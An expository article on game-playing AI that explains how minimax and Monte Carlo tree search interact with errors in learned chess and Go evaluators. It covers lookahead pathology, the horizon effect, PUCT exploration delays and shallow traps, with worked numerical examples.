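# Does deeper search correct systematic blind spots in learned position evaluators?

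## How a game program combines a learned evaluator with search

The strongest chess and Go programs combine an evaluator with a search. The evaluator, which is a neural network in current programs, scores a position without looking any moves ahead. The search tries possible continuations and uses the evaluator to score the positions it reaches. Some evaluators misjudge whole families of positions, always in the same direction, and a longer search may not correct these errors.

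Search is the usual remedy for a weak evaluator, and it is often powerful. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) compares AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, with the same network choosing chess moves without search. Search adds 1,000 points on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in every 300 games.

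A search rarely reaches the end of the game, so the evaluator must score the positions where it stops. Search therefore still depends on the evaluator whose errors it is meant to correct. Klein (2022) says in *Neural Networks for Chess* that a chess engine with an incorrect evaluator will be weak however powerful its search. Klein's example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1995 it lost a game to Fritz, a program for home computers, despite having vastly more computing power. One game proves little, but IBM evidently saw the problem, since it hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve the evaluator after Kasparov won the first match in 1996.

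### What the evaluator reports and how it learns

The simplest chess evaluators count pieces. Klein's teaching version gives 100 for a pawn, 310 for a knight, 320 for a bishop, 500 for a rook and 900 for a queen, adjusts for how central each piece is, and subtracts Black's total from White's. Chess programs still quote their scores in pawns, although the scores no longer correspond directly to material. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, a score of +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, and 0.0 means a nearly certain draw.

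AlphaZero's network has two outputs. The first is a value v that estimates the game's result, from −1 (a sure loss) to +1 (a sure win). The second assigns a probability to each legal move and is called the policy prior because the network produces it before any search. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has the same two outputs but expresses the value as a probability of winning.

Both outputs come from self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started AlphaZero with random weights and had it play millions of games against itself, with a short search before every move. For each position they kept π, the share of the search that each move had received, and z, the final result of the game (−1, 0 or +1). Training then adjusted the network to reduce

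(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the policy prior for move a, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the results of actual games. The second pulls the policy prior towards the conclusions of the search, so that the next search starts from better guesses and the next batch of games is a little stronger.

Wu (2019) points out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that the policy output gets a rich target at every move, while the value output gets one noisy win or loss per game. Suppose the network rates a cluster of stones as safe, the opponent captures it, and the game is lost. The label "loss" does not identify the stones responsible, so the network may need many such games to learn the cause. Wu therefore also trained KataGo to predict the final owner of every point on the board, and these ownership labels identify the captured stones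 directly. Wu presents this explanation of why it helps as an intuition, without formal evidence. Patterns that rarely arise in self-play produce few labels of either kind.

Stockfish learns from searches instead of from the results of its own games. In the original scheme, which Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) describe in *Chess AI*, engineers trained a small, fast network to predict the score that Stockfish's older hand-written evaluator gave after a moderately deep search, so a single evaluation captured some of what that search would find. Stockfish's developers later trained version 18 on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that set out to reproduce AlphaZero, and version 19 on hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. A network trained this way can learn the misjudgements of the evaluator it imitates as well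 as its knowledge.

### Minimax, with numbers

A program needs a rule that turns scores at the frontier, the edge of the search tree, into a score for the position on the board. Programmers call that step the backup. The classical rule is minimax. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. A ply is one move by one player, so this tree is two plies deep. The evaluator scores the four frontier positions, in pawns from White's side:

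| White plays | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Minimax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | −0.6 | +0.9 | −0.6 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth +0.1 and B is worth −0.6. White therefore plays A, and the search returns +0.1. The +0.9 does not affect the result because Black can avoid it.

Alpha-beta search, which Stockfish uses, reaches the same answer as plain minimax with less work. After finding that A is worth +0.1, the program turns to B and finds a reply worth −0.6. B cannot then be worth more than −0.6, so the program skips the other reply. For one position, Klein counted 46,828 nodes (positions examined) for plain minimax at depth three and 9,050 for alpha-beta. The reduction depends heavily on examining good moves first.

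### One visit of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela instead use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) traces the method to computer Go in 2006 and notes its appeal for games that lack a trustworthy evaluator. MCTS grows its tree one visit at a time. For every move in the tree, the program stores a visit count, a running total of scores, their mean, and the policy prior.

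A visit starts with selection. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of its mean score so far and a bonus that is large for moves with a high prior and few visits (the exact rule is the PUCT formula). On the opponent's turns, it chooses from the opponent's side. Selection ends at a position that is not yet in the tree, and the network gives that position a value and each move from it a prior. If the game is already over there, the program uses the true result under the rules instead.

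In the last step, backup, the program adds the new value to the total of every move along the path and recomputes the means. For example, a move with four visits and a total of +1.2 has a mean of +0.30. If a fifth visit through it ends at a position that the network scores at −0.80, the total drops to +0.40 and the mean to +0.08.

Under minimax, if the opponent could force that bad position, the score would have fallen to −0.80 at once. With averaging, the score falls more gradually, as later visits tend to follow the opponent's strong reply and lower the mean. When the visits run out, AlphaZero in match play chooses the most-visited move.

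### Depth, nodes and visits

Depth is the number of plies from the current position to the frontier. Plain minimax examines every position within that distance, so it needs a depth of nine to find a mate in five moves. In a modern engine, the stated depth only loosely describes what was searched. Stockfish discards unpromising branches, searches others to less than the stated depth, and follows forcing moves such as checks beyond it. According to its FAQ, version 15.1 at high depths considers about 1.5 moves per ply on average, out of the 20 to 40 that are usually legal.

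Maharaj and colleagues tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous endgame study. In a corrected version, White can force mate in 30 plies, but the engine reached a nominal depth of 37 before it found the first move. In the uncorrected version, which White also wins, the engine's evaluation was −2.84 pawns at depth 30 and +3.99 at depth 39.

Nodes measure effort more directly, but the computation per node varies widely between programs. In 2017 AlphaZero, which evaluated positions with a deep neural network, examined 80,000 chess positions a second. Stockfish, which had no network yet and used a quick hand-written formula, examined 70 million a second. Programs also differ in how much progress they make per node. When Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela the first move of the corrected puzzle, it found the mate after 5.5 million nodes, while Stockfish needed around 500 million from the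 same position. Without that hint, Leela had missed the win after searching 60 million nodes.

Each visit adds roughly one position to an MCTS tree, and that position may be at any depth. A search of 800 visits may go twenty plies deep in one line and only one ply deep in another. Visits therefore can't be converted into plies, and "ten times more search" has a clear meaning only within one program.

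### The rules of Go, briefly

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones at once. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

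A group that surrounds two separate empty points is permanently safe, because an enemy stone on either point would have no liberties and the enemy cannot fill both in one turn. The ko rule forbids a player from immediately restoring the previous board position. Without it, the players could capture and recapture the same single stone forever. A player who wants to retake must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat the opponent must answer.

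The game ends when both players pass. Each player scores one point for every crossing they occupy or surround, and White, who moves second, gets extra points called komi, typically 7.5, as compensation. Capturing a large group can swing the score by dozens of points in one move, long after the mistake that made the capture unavoidable.

### Random error and systematic error

Every position in these games has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly. An evaluator's error is the difference between its score and that value. Errors are random when they fall in both directions and an overestimate in one position does not help predict an overestimate in another. They are systematic when they have the same sign across a whole class of positions, such as all overestimates.

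Suppose a search reaches 16 frontier positions, all truly worth 0, and the evaluator's error on each is independently +0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability. The average of the 16 scores will typically be off by only about 0.1. If the evaluator instead scores every position at +0.4, both averaging and minimax return +0.4, whether the search reaches 16 positions or 16,000.

Silver and colleagues argued that averaging might suit a neural network because errors of the first sort tend to cancel over a large tree, whereas minimax carries the biggest ones up to the root. Their concern about minimax now looks weaker in practice, since Stockfish wins engine championships with alpha-beta search and a neural network. Their argument for averaging doesn't apply to errors that all point the same way, because those don't cancel.

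A systematic blind spot is a recognisable class of positions that the evaluator misjudges in the same direction. For example, piece counting misjudges positions where a capture is pending, always in favour of the side that captured last. Klein shows a position in which White's queen can take a defended knight. If the search stops after that capture, the count puts White a knight ahead, but Black takes the queen on the next move, so searching one more ply exposes the mistake. Engines deal with this by searching through the captures before they call the evaluator, a technique known as quiescence search.

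Other classes of blind spot are harder for search to correct. In a chess fortress, the side with more material cannot break through, and the position may look much the same after fifty more moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained Go program that beats KataGo by leading it to lose a cyclic group, which is a group that forms a closed loop around other stones.

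### The right move and the right value

A search can choose a move that keeps the best available result, and it can estimate the position's true value accurately, but doing one does not guarantee the other. Suppose a player has two moves, A, which wins, and B, which loses. The true chance of winning is then 100%. A search that ends with 35% for A and 20% for B chooses the winning move, even though its estimate of 35% means the player is probably losing. If the search instead ends with 90% for A and 95% for B, its estimate is close to the true value, but it chooses the losing move.

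An experiment may find that deeper search improves a program's choice of move but not its estimate of a position's value, or the reverse. Matches between programs test the choice of move, while an analyst who asks whether a position is drawn wants the value.

The evaluator and the search can fail together. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested the program on Go endgame puzzles that an exact solver could work out. In one puzzle, White has a single winning move. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move it considered, and after 25,600 visits nearly all its search effort went into a losing move. In a second puzzle, the estimates were high for both winning and losing moves. KataGo began to choose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, but switched to a losing one when it searched longer.

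## What happens to the evaluator's errors when search goes deeper

Minimax can't make the evaluator's worst error larger. If every score at the frontier is within some margin ε of that position's true value, the score that the search returns for the current position is also within ε of its true value, at any depth.

The proof works back from the frontier one ply at a time. In a position with White to move, minimax takes the highest score among the positions one ply later. If each of those scores is within ε of its true value, the highest is at most ε too high, because the move with that score is truly worth at least the score minus ε, and White's position is worth at least as much as any of White's moves. It is also at most ε too low, because the best move's score is at least its true value minus ε, and the highest score can't be lower than that. The same argument applies with Black to move,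 except that minimax takes the lowest score. Repeating this step at every ply extends the bound to the current position.

Similarly, the move the search picks is at most 2ε worse than the best move, because the search can score the picked move up to ε too high and the best move up to ε too low.

These guarantees are useful if the evaluator is never wrong by more than a quarter of a pawn. If it overrates some positions by three pawns, ε is at least 3, and a drawn position may look easily won. The proof does not show that ε shrinks as the depth grows. The guarantee improves only when the new frontier consists of positions that the evaluator scores more accurately, or of finished games, whose scores are exact.

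### A blind spot that search never leaves

An error that is the same at every position, like the +0.4 error described earlier, passes through the search unchanged. It doesn't affect the order of the moves, so the program chooses the same move it would without the error but reports the wrong value. Neither result is guaranteed once some lines end in finished games, because the scores of those games don't include the error.

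Real blind spots vary from position to position, but a weaker condition has much the same effect. Let S be a set of positions with White to move that the evaluator scores at +3 or more. Suppose that in each, White has a quiet move, such as a king move that captures nothing, after which every Black reply leads back into S. Then a search to any even depth from a position in S returns at least +3, as long as it reaches no finished game.

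The proof is by induction. At depth zero the program calls the evaluator, so the result is at least +3. Now we assume the claim holds for searches of 2n plies and consider a search two plies deeper. After White's quiet move, every Black reply leads to a position in S with 2n plies left to search, and by assumption each of those searches returns at least +3. Black picks the lowest of these results, so the quiet move scores at least +3. White picks the move with the highest score, so the alternatives to the quiet move cannot lower the result. Odd depths work the same way if the evaluator also gives at least +3 to the position immediately after each quiet move.

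This argument doesn't use the true value. In the following example, White is a piece ahead but can't make progress, so the position is worth 0. The third column shows the evaluator's scores for the positions reached after two plies, and the fourth shows the minimax scores of the same positions when the program searches two plies further.

| White's move | Black's reply | Two-ply search | Four-ply search |
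|---|---|---|---|
| King move | First | +3.1 | +3.2 |
| King move | Second | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Pawn sacrifice | First | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Pawn sacrifice | Second | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The king move scores +3.0 in both searches and the sacrifice 0.0, so the program returns +3.0 each time, and would do the same at twenty plies. Averaging would not correct the error either, because the mean of scores that are all at least +3 is at least +3. Only a terminal result, such as a draw under chess's repetition or fifty-move rule, can correct the score.

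### A blind spot that ends in a capture

In a second example, White's rook can take a pawn or retreat. If the rook takes the pawn, Black can trap the rook with a quiet reply and capture it on the fourth ply whatever White does. The evaluator doesn't recognise a trapped rook.

| White's move | Black's reply | Two-ply search | Four-ply search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes pawn | Traps the rook | +3.0 | −2.0 |
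| Rook takes pawn | Any other move | +3.4 | +3.4 |
| Rook retreats | First | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| Rook retreats | Second | +1.2 | +1.0 |

The two-ply search values the pawn capture at +3.0 and the retreat at +1.0, so White takes the pawn and loses the rook. The four-ply search values the capture at −2.0, so White retreats. Both searches use the same evaluator, but the four-ply search reaches positions where the rook has already been captured, and the evaluator scores those correctly.

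The two examples differ in their distance to resolution, the number of moves between the decisive choice and the event that makes its result clear. Searching a few plies deeper reaches that event in the second example, but in the first, no such event occurs until the draw rules apply.

### The horizon effect

A program can also lengthen that distance through the moves it chooses. Berliner (1973) named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* and traced it to how the evaluator interacts with the rule for ending the search.

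*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) explains Berliner's standard example, in which Black's pawns are about to win a White bishop that cannot be saved. The program, playing White, searches three plies and then follows only captures. If the bishop retreats at once, Black advances a pawn to attack it, and the search finds the loss. But if White first offers a pawn and Black takes it, the bishop's retreat falls on the third ply, where the full search stops. The pawn advance that traps the bishop is not a capture, so the program never examines it. The program therefore counts the pawn as lost but the bishop as safe, and gives up the pawn. On the next turn the bishop is still threatened, and the program gives up a rook for a lesser piece to postpone the loss again.

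Each delay of this kind adds two plies to the search depth needed. In another of Friedel's positions, Black wins easily by giving up a rook, but many programs of the early 1980s would have sacrificed four pawns in a row to keep it, leaving only a draw. When Friedel gave a modern engine a thousandth of a second per move, it won the position without trouble. More search works here because Black eventually runs out of pawns to sacrifice, whereas White in the first example can keep making king moves indefinitely.

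Berliner's bishop example also shows that minimax selects the line with the best score rather than sampling the frontier impartially, so it can choose a line because of an error in the evaluator's score.

### When deeper minimax search picks worse moves

A bound on the worst error doesn't determine how often the search picks the right move. Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found that in some game trees, a deeper minimax search picks the right move less often. This is usually called lookahead pathology.

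Suppose every position is either a win or a loss for White, and the evaluator independently mislabels each one with probability 10%. It is White's turn, with two possible moves, and the program scores them using a one-ply search.

- If both moves win, the search reports a loss only when the evaluator mislabels both, which has a probability of 1%.
- If one wins and one loses, the evaluator must mislabel the winning move and get the losing one right, which has a probability of 9%.
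- If both lose, a single mistake is enough to produce a false win, and the probability of at least one is 19%.

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) derive these formulas in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* and point out that searching does worse than the evaluator's own 10% error rate only in the last case. They conclude that any game both players can win should contain stretches where looking further ahead adds error. Their modified minimax tracks the expected error alongside each score and stops searching where more depth would increase that error.

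*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) demonstrated the effect across a whole game, one that Judea Pearl had devised for other purposes. The game starts with a board of squares marked 1 or 0 at random. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one player cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until a single square decides the winner. The evaluator counts the squares marked 1. Nau then built an "incremental" version with the same moves and evaluator, but with a board on which neighbouring positions tend to have similar strength. The table gives the probability of a correct choice 14 moves from the end, when one move wins and the other loses.

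| Search depth in plies | Pearl's game | Incremental game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, a program that searches twelve plies deep chooses moves no better than chance. One more ply brings the search close enough to the end of the game for the evaluator to be exact, and the errors disappear. A poor evaluator near the end can't explain the errors, because its accuracy in a one-ply search rises from 60% at 14 moves from the end to 95% at three. The deeper searches chose worse moves even though they used more accurate scores.

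Nau argued that chess avoids pathology because neighbouring positions are similar, so a strong position usually leads to other strong ones. Pearl disagreed because a bad enough move can spoil almost any chess position. He instead credited the many games that end early through blunders. The evaluator's scores are reliable near such endings, and a deeper search finds more of them. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) supports Pearl's explanation with an experiment. The same program behaved pathologically when its evaluator recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, and normally when its evaluator recognised them at various levels.

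Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought these explanations together. Three factors matter most:

- **Branching factor**, the number of moves per position. More moves give more chances for a mistaken score to come out on top. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, had simulated Pearl's game seven moves from the end. With two moves per turn, going from one ply to five raised the share of correct choices from 76% to 81%. With five moves per turn, it lowered the share from 59% to 54%.
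- **Local similarity**, the degree to which nearby positions have similar true values. Low similarity favours pathology.
- **Granularity**, the number of different scores the evaluator can give. A coarse evaluator produces ties, and the program must then choose at random.

In their 2010 experiments, Zuckerman and colleagues also found pathological positions in every real game they tested. These made up 5.5% to 9.2% of positions in the chess endgames, although deeper search still helped there overall. Kalah, an African board game, was pathological throughout when the number of moves per turn was high enough.

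Classical pathology is unlikely to explain the blind spots of current chess and Go networks, because these networks give finely graded scores and most neighbouring positions in these games have similar values. Pathology requires errors to differ between neighbouring positions, so that minimax can select the error that most favours the player choosing the move. In a blind spot, neighbouring positions share the error, so deeper search leaves the result about as wrong as before.

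### A bias that minimax creates

Minimax can also turn random errors into a shared one. Suppose White has five moves, all truly worth 0, and the evaluator's error on each is +0.4 or −0.4 with equal probability. The highest score is +0.4 unless all five errors are negative, so on average it is about +0.38. If Black chooses the position with the lowest score among five such positions, the average is still about +0.28, because nearly all of the scores are too high.

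In *Search versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko measured this bias in the chess endgame of king and rook against king. They took the exact number of moves to mate from a database of all 28,056 positions that remain after removing mirror images, added random noise symmetrical around the true values, and ran minimax searches up to 32 plies deep. Deeper search reduced the typical error slightly at best, and increased it with noisier evaluators. Nearly all the scores shifted in White's favour, underestimating the number of moves to mate, and most of the shift appeared in the first two-ply search.

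Once Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the average shift, or bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth. Play also improved. They played out 25,233 positions against perfect defence, and with moderate noise White needed fewer surplus moves as the search deepened, up to a level that depended on the noise. In an early analysis that Beal had called "disappointing", minimax made scores less trustworthy. The bias explains how that could be compatible with strong play, because it shifted the scores of all candidate moves by about the same amount and left their order mostly intact.

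That result comes from one simple endgame with artificial noise. It doesn't extend to a blind spot that affects only some of the candidate moves, since a three-pawn error on a single move can change the program's choice.

### Averaging can go wrong even with a perfect evaluator

The error bound at the start of this section relies on minimax. MCTS averages scores instead, and the average of correct scores can be far from the true value. Suppose each player always has ten moves, and whoever is winning has only one move that keeps the win. White has a winning move, W, and a losing move, L. If the search visits all continuations equally and scores them correctly, the share of winning positions it finds after each move is as follows.

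| Plies from the current position | After W | After L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 9% |
| 4 | 91% | 90.9% |

The gap shrinks tenfold with every ply. Black has only one good answer to L, and equal visits bury it among nine bad ones.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, built a family of artificial games, called critical win-loss games, around this idea. Every position is a win for one side. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ, the critical rate. At γ = 0 mistakes are impossible, and at γ = 1 only one move keeps the win, as in the table. The program generates positions as the search reaches them, so the games can be as large as the experiment needs.

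They tested UCT, the classical form of MCTS, which has no policy prior. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

mean score + c √(log n / m),

where n is the number of visits to the position, m is the number of visits to the move, and c sets how strongly the search favours neglected moves. Their Theorem 1 states that when γ = 1, a search of N visits becomes pathological even with a perfect evaluator if c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)).

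That condition is extreme. For scores between 0 and 1, c is usually set to √2, or about 1.4. The theorem requires a c of about 8,500 for a search of 1,000 visits and 6.6 million for one of 100,000. With such values, the bonus far exceeds any difference in score, and the search spreads its visits evenly, level by level. No sensible programmer would use them, so the theorem alone is little cause for concern.

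The experiments are more troubling because pathology appeared at much lower values of c. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting, each 50 plies deep, and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 visits. To imitate a real evaluator, they collected the scores Stockfish gave about 100,000 chess positions without search, separated the winning positions from the losing ones, and drew scores at random from the matching group. At γ = 1, longer searches chose worse moves for every value of c, every branching factor and every evaluator they tried. At γ = 0.9 this happened mainly when the branching factor and c were large, and at γ = 0.5 it hardly ever happened. Alpha-beta search was also vulnerable, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more. In Pearl's game, UCT showed almost no pathology.

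Using deep Stockfish searches as a stand-in for the truth, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated that the critical rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled. This probably overstates the danger. They allowed no draws and looked only at the sign of the score, so a drop from +0.1 to −0.1 counts as turning a win into a loss. Their artificial evaluator also makes independent errors on neighbouring positions, which a neural network does not, and UCT lacks the policy prior that steers AlphaZero and KataGo away from most bad moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real games.

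### What unlimited visits guarantee

Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced UCT and proved that it is consistent, meaning that the probability of choosing a wrong move tends to zero as the number of visits grows. A move's exploration bonus rises while the search visits other moves, so every move eventually gets another visit. In a finite game, the search therefore reaches final positions and the best moves come to dominate the averages, so enough visits will correct any blind spot in the evaluator.

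The proof sets no practical limit on how long this takes. In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed a bad case, a one-player puzzle with D steps where the player can stop or continue at each step. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, and the reward for stopping falls steadily to 0 at the last step. Continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. With 20 steps, the rewards for stopping are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on. Until the search first reaches the end, every reward it finds suggests stopping early.

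The number of visits before that happens grows faster than any ordinary exponential. For standard UCT, it is at least a tower of D − 1 nested exponentials. Coquelin and Munos also analysed a version with a larger bonus for neglected moves, which still needs more than 10^156,837 visits when D is 20. These figures are worst cases for a one-player problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan note that nobody could hide a single winning line this way in their two-player games, because a winning strategy must answer every reply and so leads to a huge number of winning endings.

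Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer rule, with an exploration bonus that grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. It avoids the very long delays, but near the root it divides visits almost equally between good and bad moves for a time exponential in D. Nguyen and Ramanujan warn that this extra exploration can create other problems, since in their theorem a winning move and a losing one look alike because visits are spread evenly.

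## Why a search can leave the refuting move unexamined

The proof that MCTS eventually chooses the right move assumes unlimited visits. A search of realistic length corrects an error only if it examines the moves that expose the error. In AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela, one network produces both the policy prior and the value, so a network that misjudges a position may also give the refuting move a very low prior.

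### How long an unlikely move waits

At each position in the tree, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's mean score so far, P is its prior, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and C sets the strength of exploration. This is the PUCT rule. The older UCT rule tries every move once before it tries any move twice, but PUCT has no such requirement.

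Suppose one favourite move has received nearly all the visits. Its n is close to N, so its bonus is tiny. An untried move has n = 0 and a bonus of C·P·√N. The program first tries it when that bonus exceeds Δ, the gap between the favourite's mean score and the provisional score that the program gives to untried moves. Rearranging C·P·√N > Δ gives

N > (Δ / (C·P))².

With a gap Δ of 0.5, a prior P of 0.001 and a C of 1.25, Δ/(C·P) is 400, so the search needs 400², or 160,000, visits before it tries the move. Halving the prior would quadruple that number.

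AlphaZero shortens this wait because its C grows slowly during the search:

C = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652).

DeepMind published these constants in its paper on MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). The same values appear in the AlphaZero settings quoted in *Alphazero news*, a TalkChess forum thread. After 43,000 visits, C has risen to 2.41, and 2.41 × 0.001 × √43,000 is about 0.5, so the program tries the move after about 43,000 visits instead of 160,000.

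### Where the gap comes from

According to the *Alphazero Primer* from the Leela project (Lc0), AlphaZero gives an untried move a score of 0, which means a draw. If the favourite move scores +0.5, an untried move starts 0.5 behind it. If every move tried so far scores −0.5, the untried moves start ahead, so the program soon tries them all. This helps with blind spots, since the refutation often belongs to the side that the network rates as losing. Leela instead gives an untried move the position's mean score minus some amount, so the move starts behind the favourite even in a bad position.

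One visit may not be enough, because it returns the network's score for the position after the refuting move, and that score may also be wrong. The move's bonus then falls by half, because 1 + n rises from 1 to 2. If the gap stays the same, the kth visit comes after (kΔ/(C·P))² total visits. With C fixed at 1.25, the move in the example gets its second visit after 640,000 total visits and its tenth after 16 million.

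In self-play, AlphaZero also mixes random noise into the priors at the current position, with a weight of one quarter. In a training search of 800 visits, a move with a prior of 0.001 can overcome a value gap of only about 0.04 without the noise. If there are 30 legal moves, the noise raises that prior to about 0.009 on average, enough to overcome a gap of 0.33. The noise applies only at the current position, so it doesn't raise the priors of unlikely moves deeper in the tree.

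### When the refutation needs two unlikely moves

Some refutations work only if the same player finds a second unlikely move later in the line. If r = Δ/(C·P) is the same for both moves, the search must visit the position where the second move becomes available r² times before it tries that move. Sending that many visits through the first move takes (r × r²)², or r⁶, visits in total. The table shows the approximate totals for a gap of 0.5.

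| Prior of each move | First move tried, fixed C | First move tried, growing C | Second move tried, fixed C | Second move tried, growing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 | 64 | 262,000 | 59,000 |
| 1% | 1,600 | 1,430 | 4.1 billion | 60 million |
| 0.1% | 160,000 | 43,000 | 4.1 quadrillion | 1.25 trillion |

At a prior of 5% neither move is especially obscure, yet the pair still takes tens of thousands of visits.

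These figures are rough because they assume that the gap never changes and that the opponent's reply between the two moves receives nearly all the visits. In a real search the favourite's score drifts, and a drop of a few tenths can make the search try a new move at once. The figures also depend on the scale of the scores. The MuZero paper assumes scores from 0 to 1 in board games. On a scale from −1 to +1, Δ is twice as large for the same difference in winning chances, and the wait for a first visit is four times as long.

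### How averaging delays a refutation

After the search finds a refutation, the move's average still includes all the earlier scores. Suppose a move has 10,000 visits and a mean of +0.6, and the best alternative has a mean of +0.2. A single visit that scores −0.8 lowers the first move's mean to 0.5999. Even if every later visit also scores −0.8, the mean takes another 4,000 visits to fall to +0.2. AlphaZero plays the most-visited move, so an alternative that started with few visits then needs about 14,000 of its own to overtake it, and the program's choice might change only after about 28,000 visits in total.

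Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, derived a formula for this delay. If a move has had n visits with a mean of q, and every further visit scores +1, the mean reaches a target t after

n (t − q) / (1 − t)

more visits. The delay is proportional to the visits already spent, so a mistake costs more to undo the longer it lasts.

Ramanujan and colleagues also measured the delay in artificial games 20 plies deep, with two moves to choose from each turn. One first move won and the other lost, but the losing move led to better results on average. In the games where the win was easy to find and the refutation of the losing move lay deep, UCT needed about 560 visits to settle on a winning score if its first samples favoured the right move, and 3,800 if they favoured the wrong one. They suggest that the search might recover faster with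 another backup rule, but warn that simply switching to minimax tends to make it brittle.

### Shallow traps

A program can also misjudge a move whose refutation is only a few plies long. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) defines a level-k trap as a position where the last move gave the opponent a forced win of depth k. A minimax search of k + 1 plies from the position before that move always finds the forced win.

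Such traps are common in chess. In about 12% of the positions reached after 47 plies in 200 grandmaster games, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or less. Ramanujan and colleagues expected such traps to be very rare in Go, where territory decides the result and games seldom end abruptly.

UCT then searched about as many nodes as minimax needed to find each trap. A trap move should score close to −1, since it loses by force.

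| Trap level | UCT's score for its preferred move | UCT's score for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT scored the trap move lower each time, but by at most 0.01 at levels 5 and 7. To rule out too few visits as the cause, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search from the trap position and allowed ten times as many nodes as minimax had needed. The score converged to −1 for the level-3 trap but generally stayed above −0.15 for the deeper ones, although some runs on level-7 traps found the win.

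UCT searched too deep. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its effort more than five plies down, and in the level-7 trap, it spent about 95% of its effort more than seven plies down. The win was within those depths, but it required the right answer to every defence, and UCT kept searching other lines that looked promising.

A better evaluator did not solve the problem. In their other paper, Ramanujan and colleagues replaced UCT's random playouts (games finished with random moves) with the evaluator from GNU Chess. UCT improved greatly, but with 50,000 visits it was still only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search with the same evaluator. They also looked for "soft traps", where a mistake costs a large advantage instead of the game. In 26 of 50 grandmaster games, they found at least one position where two-ply and eight-ply searches disagreed substantially about the value of the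 best move.

These experiments do not show that modern MCTS programs fall into every shallow trap. They used UCT without a policy prior, and AlphaZero and Leela later played chess far better than any human with a search of the same family. Programmers can also use a method called MCTS-Solver, which changes the backup so that a proven win or loss overrides the average. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that this was enough to handle shallow traps in the board game Breakthrough, even with random playouts. MCTS-Solver works only when the search reaches the end of the game, so it can't prove that a position is bad merely because a piece is about to be captured.

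### How alpha-beta engines skip moves

Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which skips moves that cannot affect the result, but it also takes shortcuts that can miss a good move. Maharaj and colleagues divide these shortcuts into two kinds.

- **Forward pruning** discards branches that are unlikely to matter. In futility pruning, for example, the engine abandons a position whose score is far below what the player can already get elsewhere. That score comes from the evaluator, so a blind spot can cause the engine to discard the refutation.
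- **Reductions** keep a branch but search it less deeply. The engine sorts the moves by how promising they look and gives those near the end of the list fewer plies, a technique called late move reductions.

Stockfish and AlphaZero both have safeguards against overlooking a move. In Stockfish, each pruning technique stops applying beyond a certain depth, and branches searched to a reduced depth are still searched further as the overall search deepens. Stockfish therefore needs extra plies to examine an unlikely move, while AlphaZero examines it once its exploration bonus is large enough.

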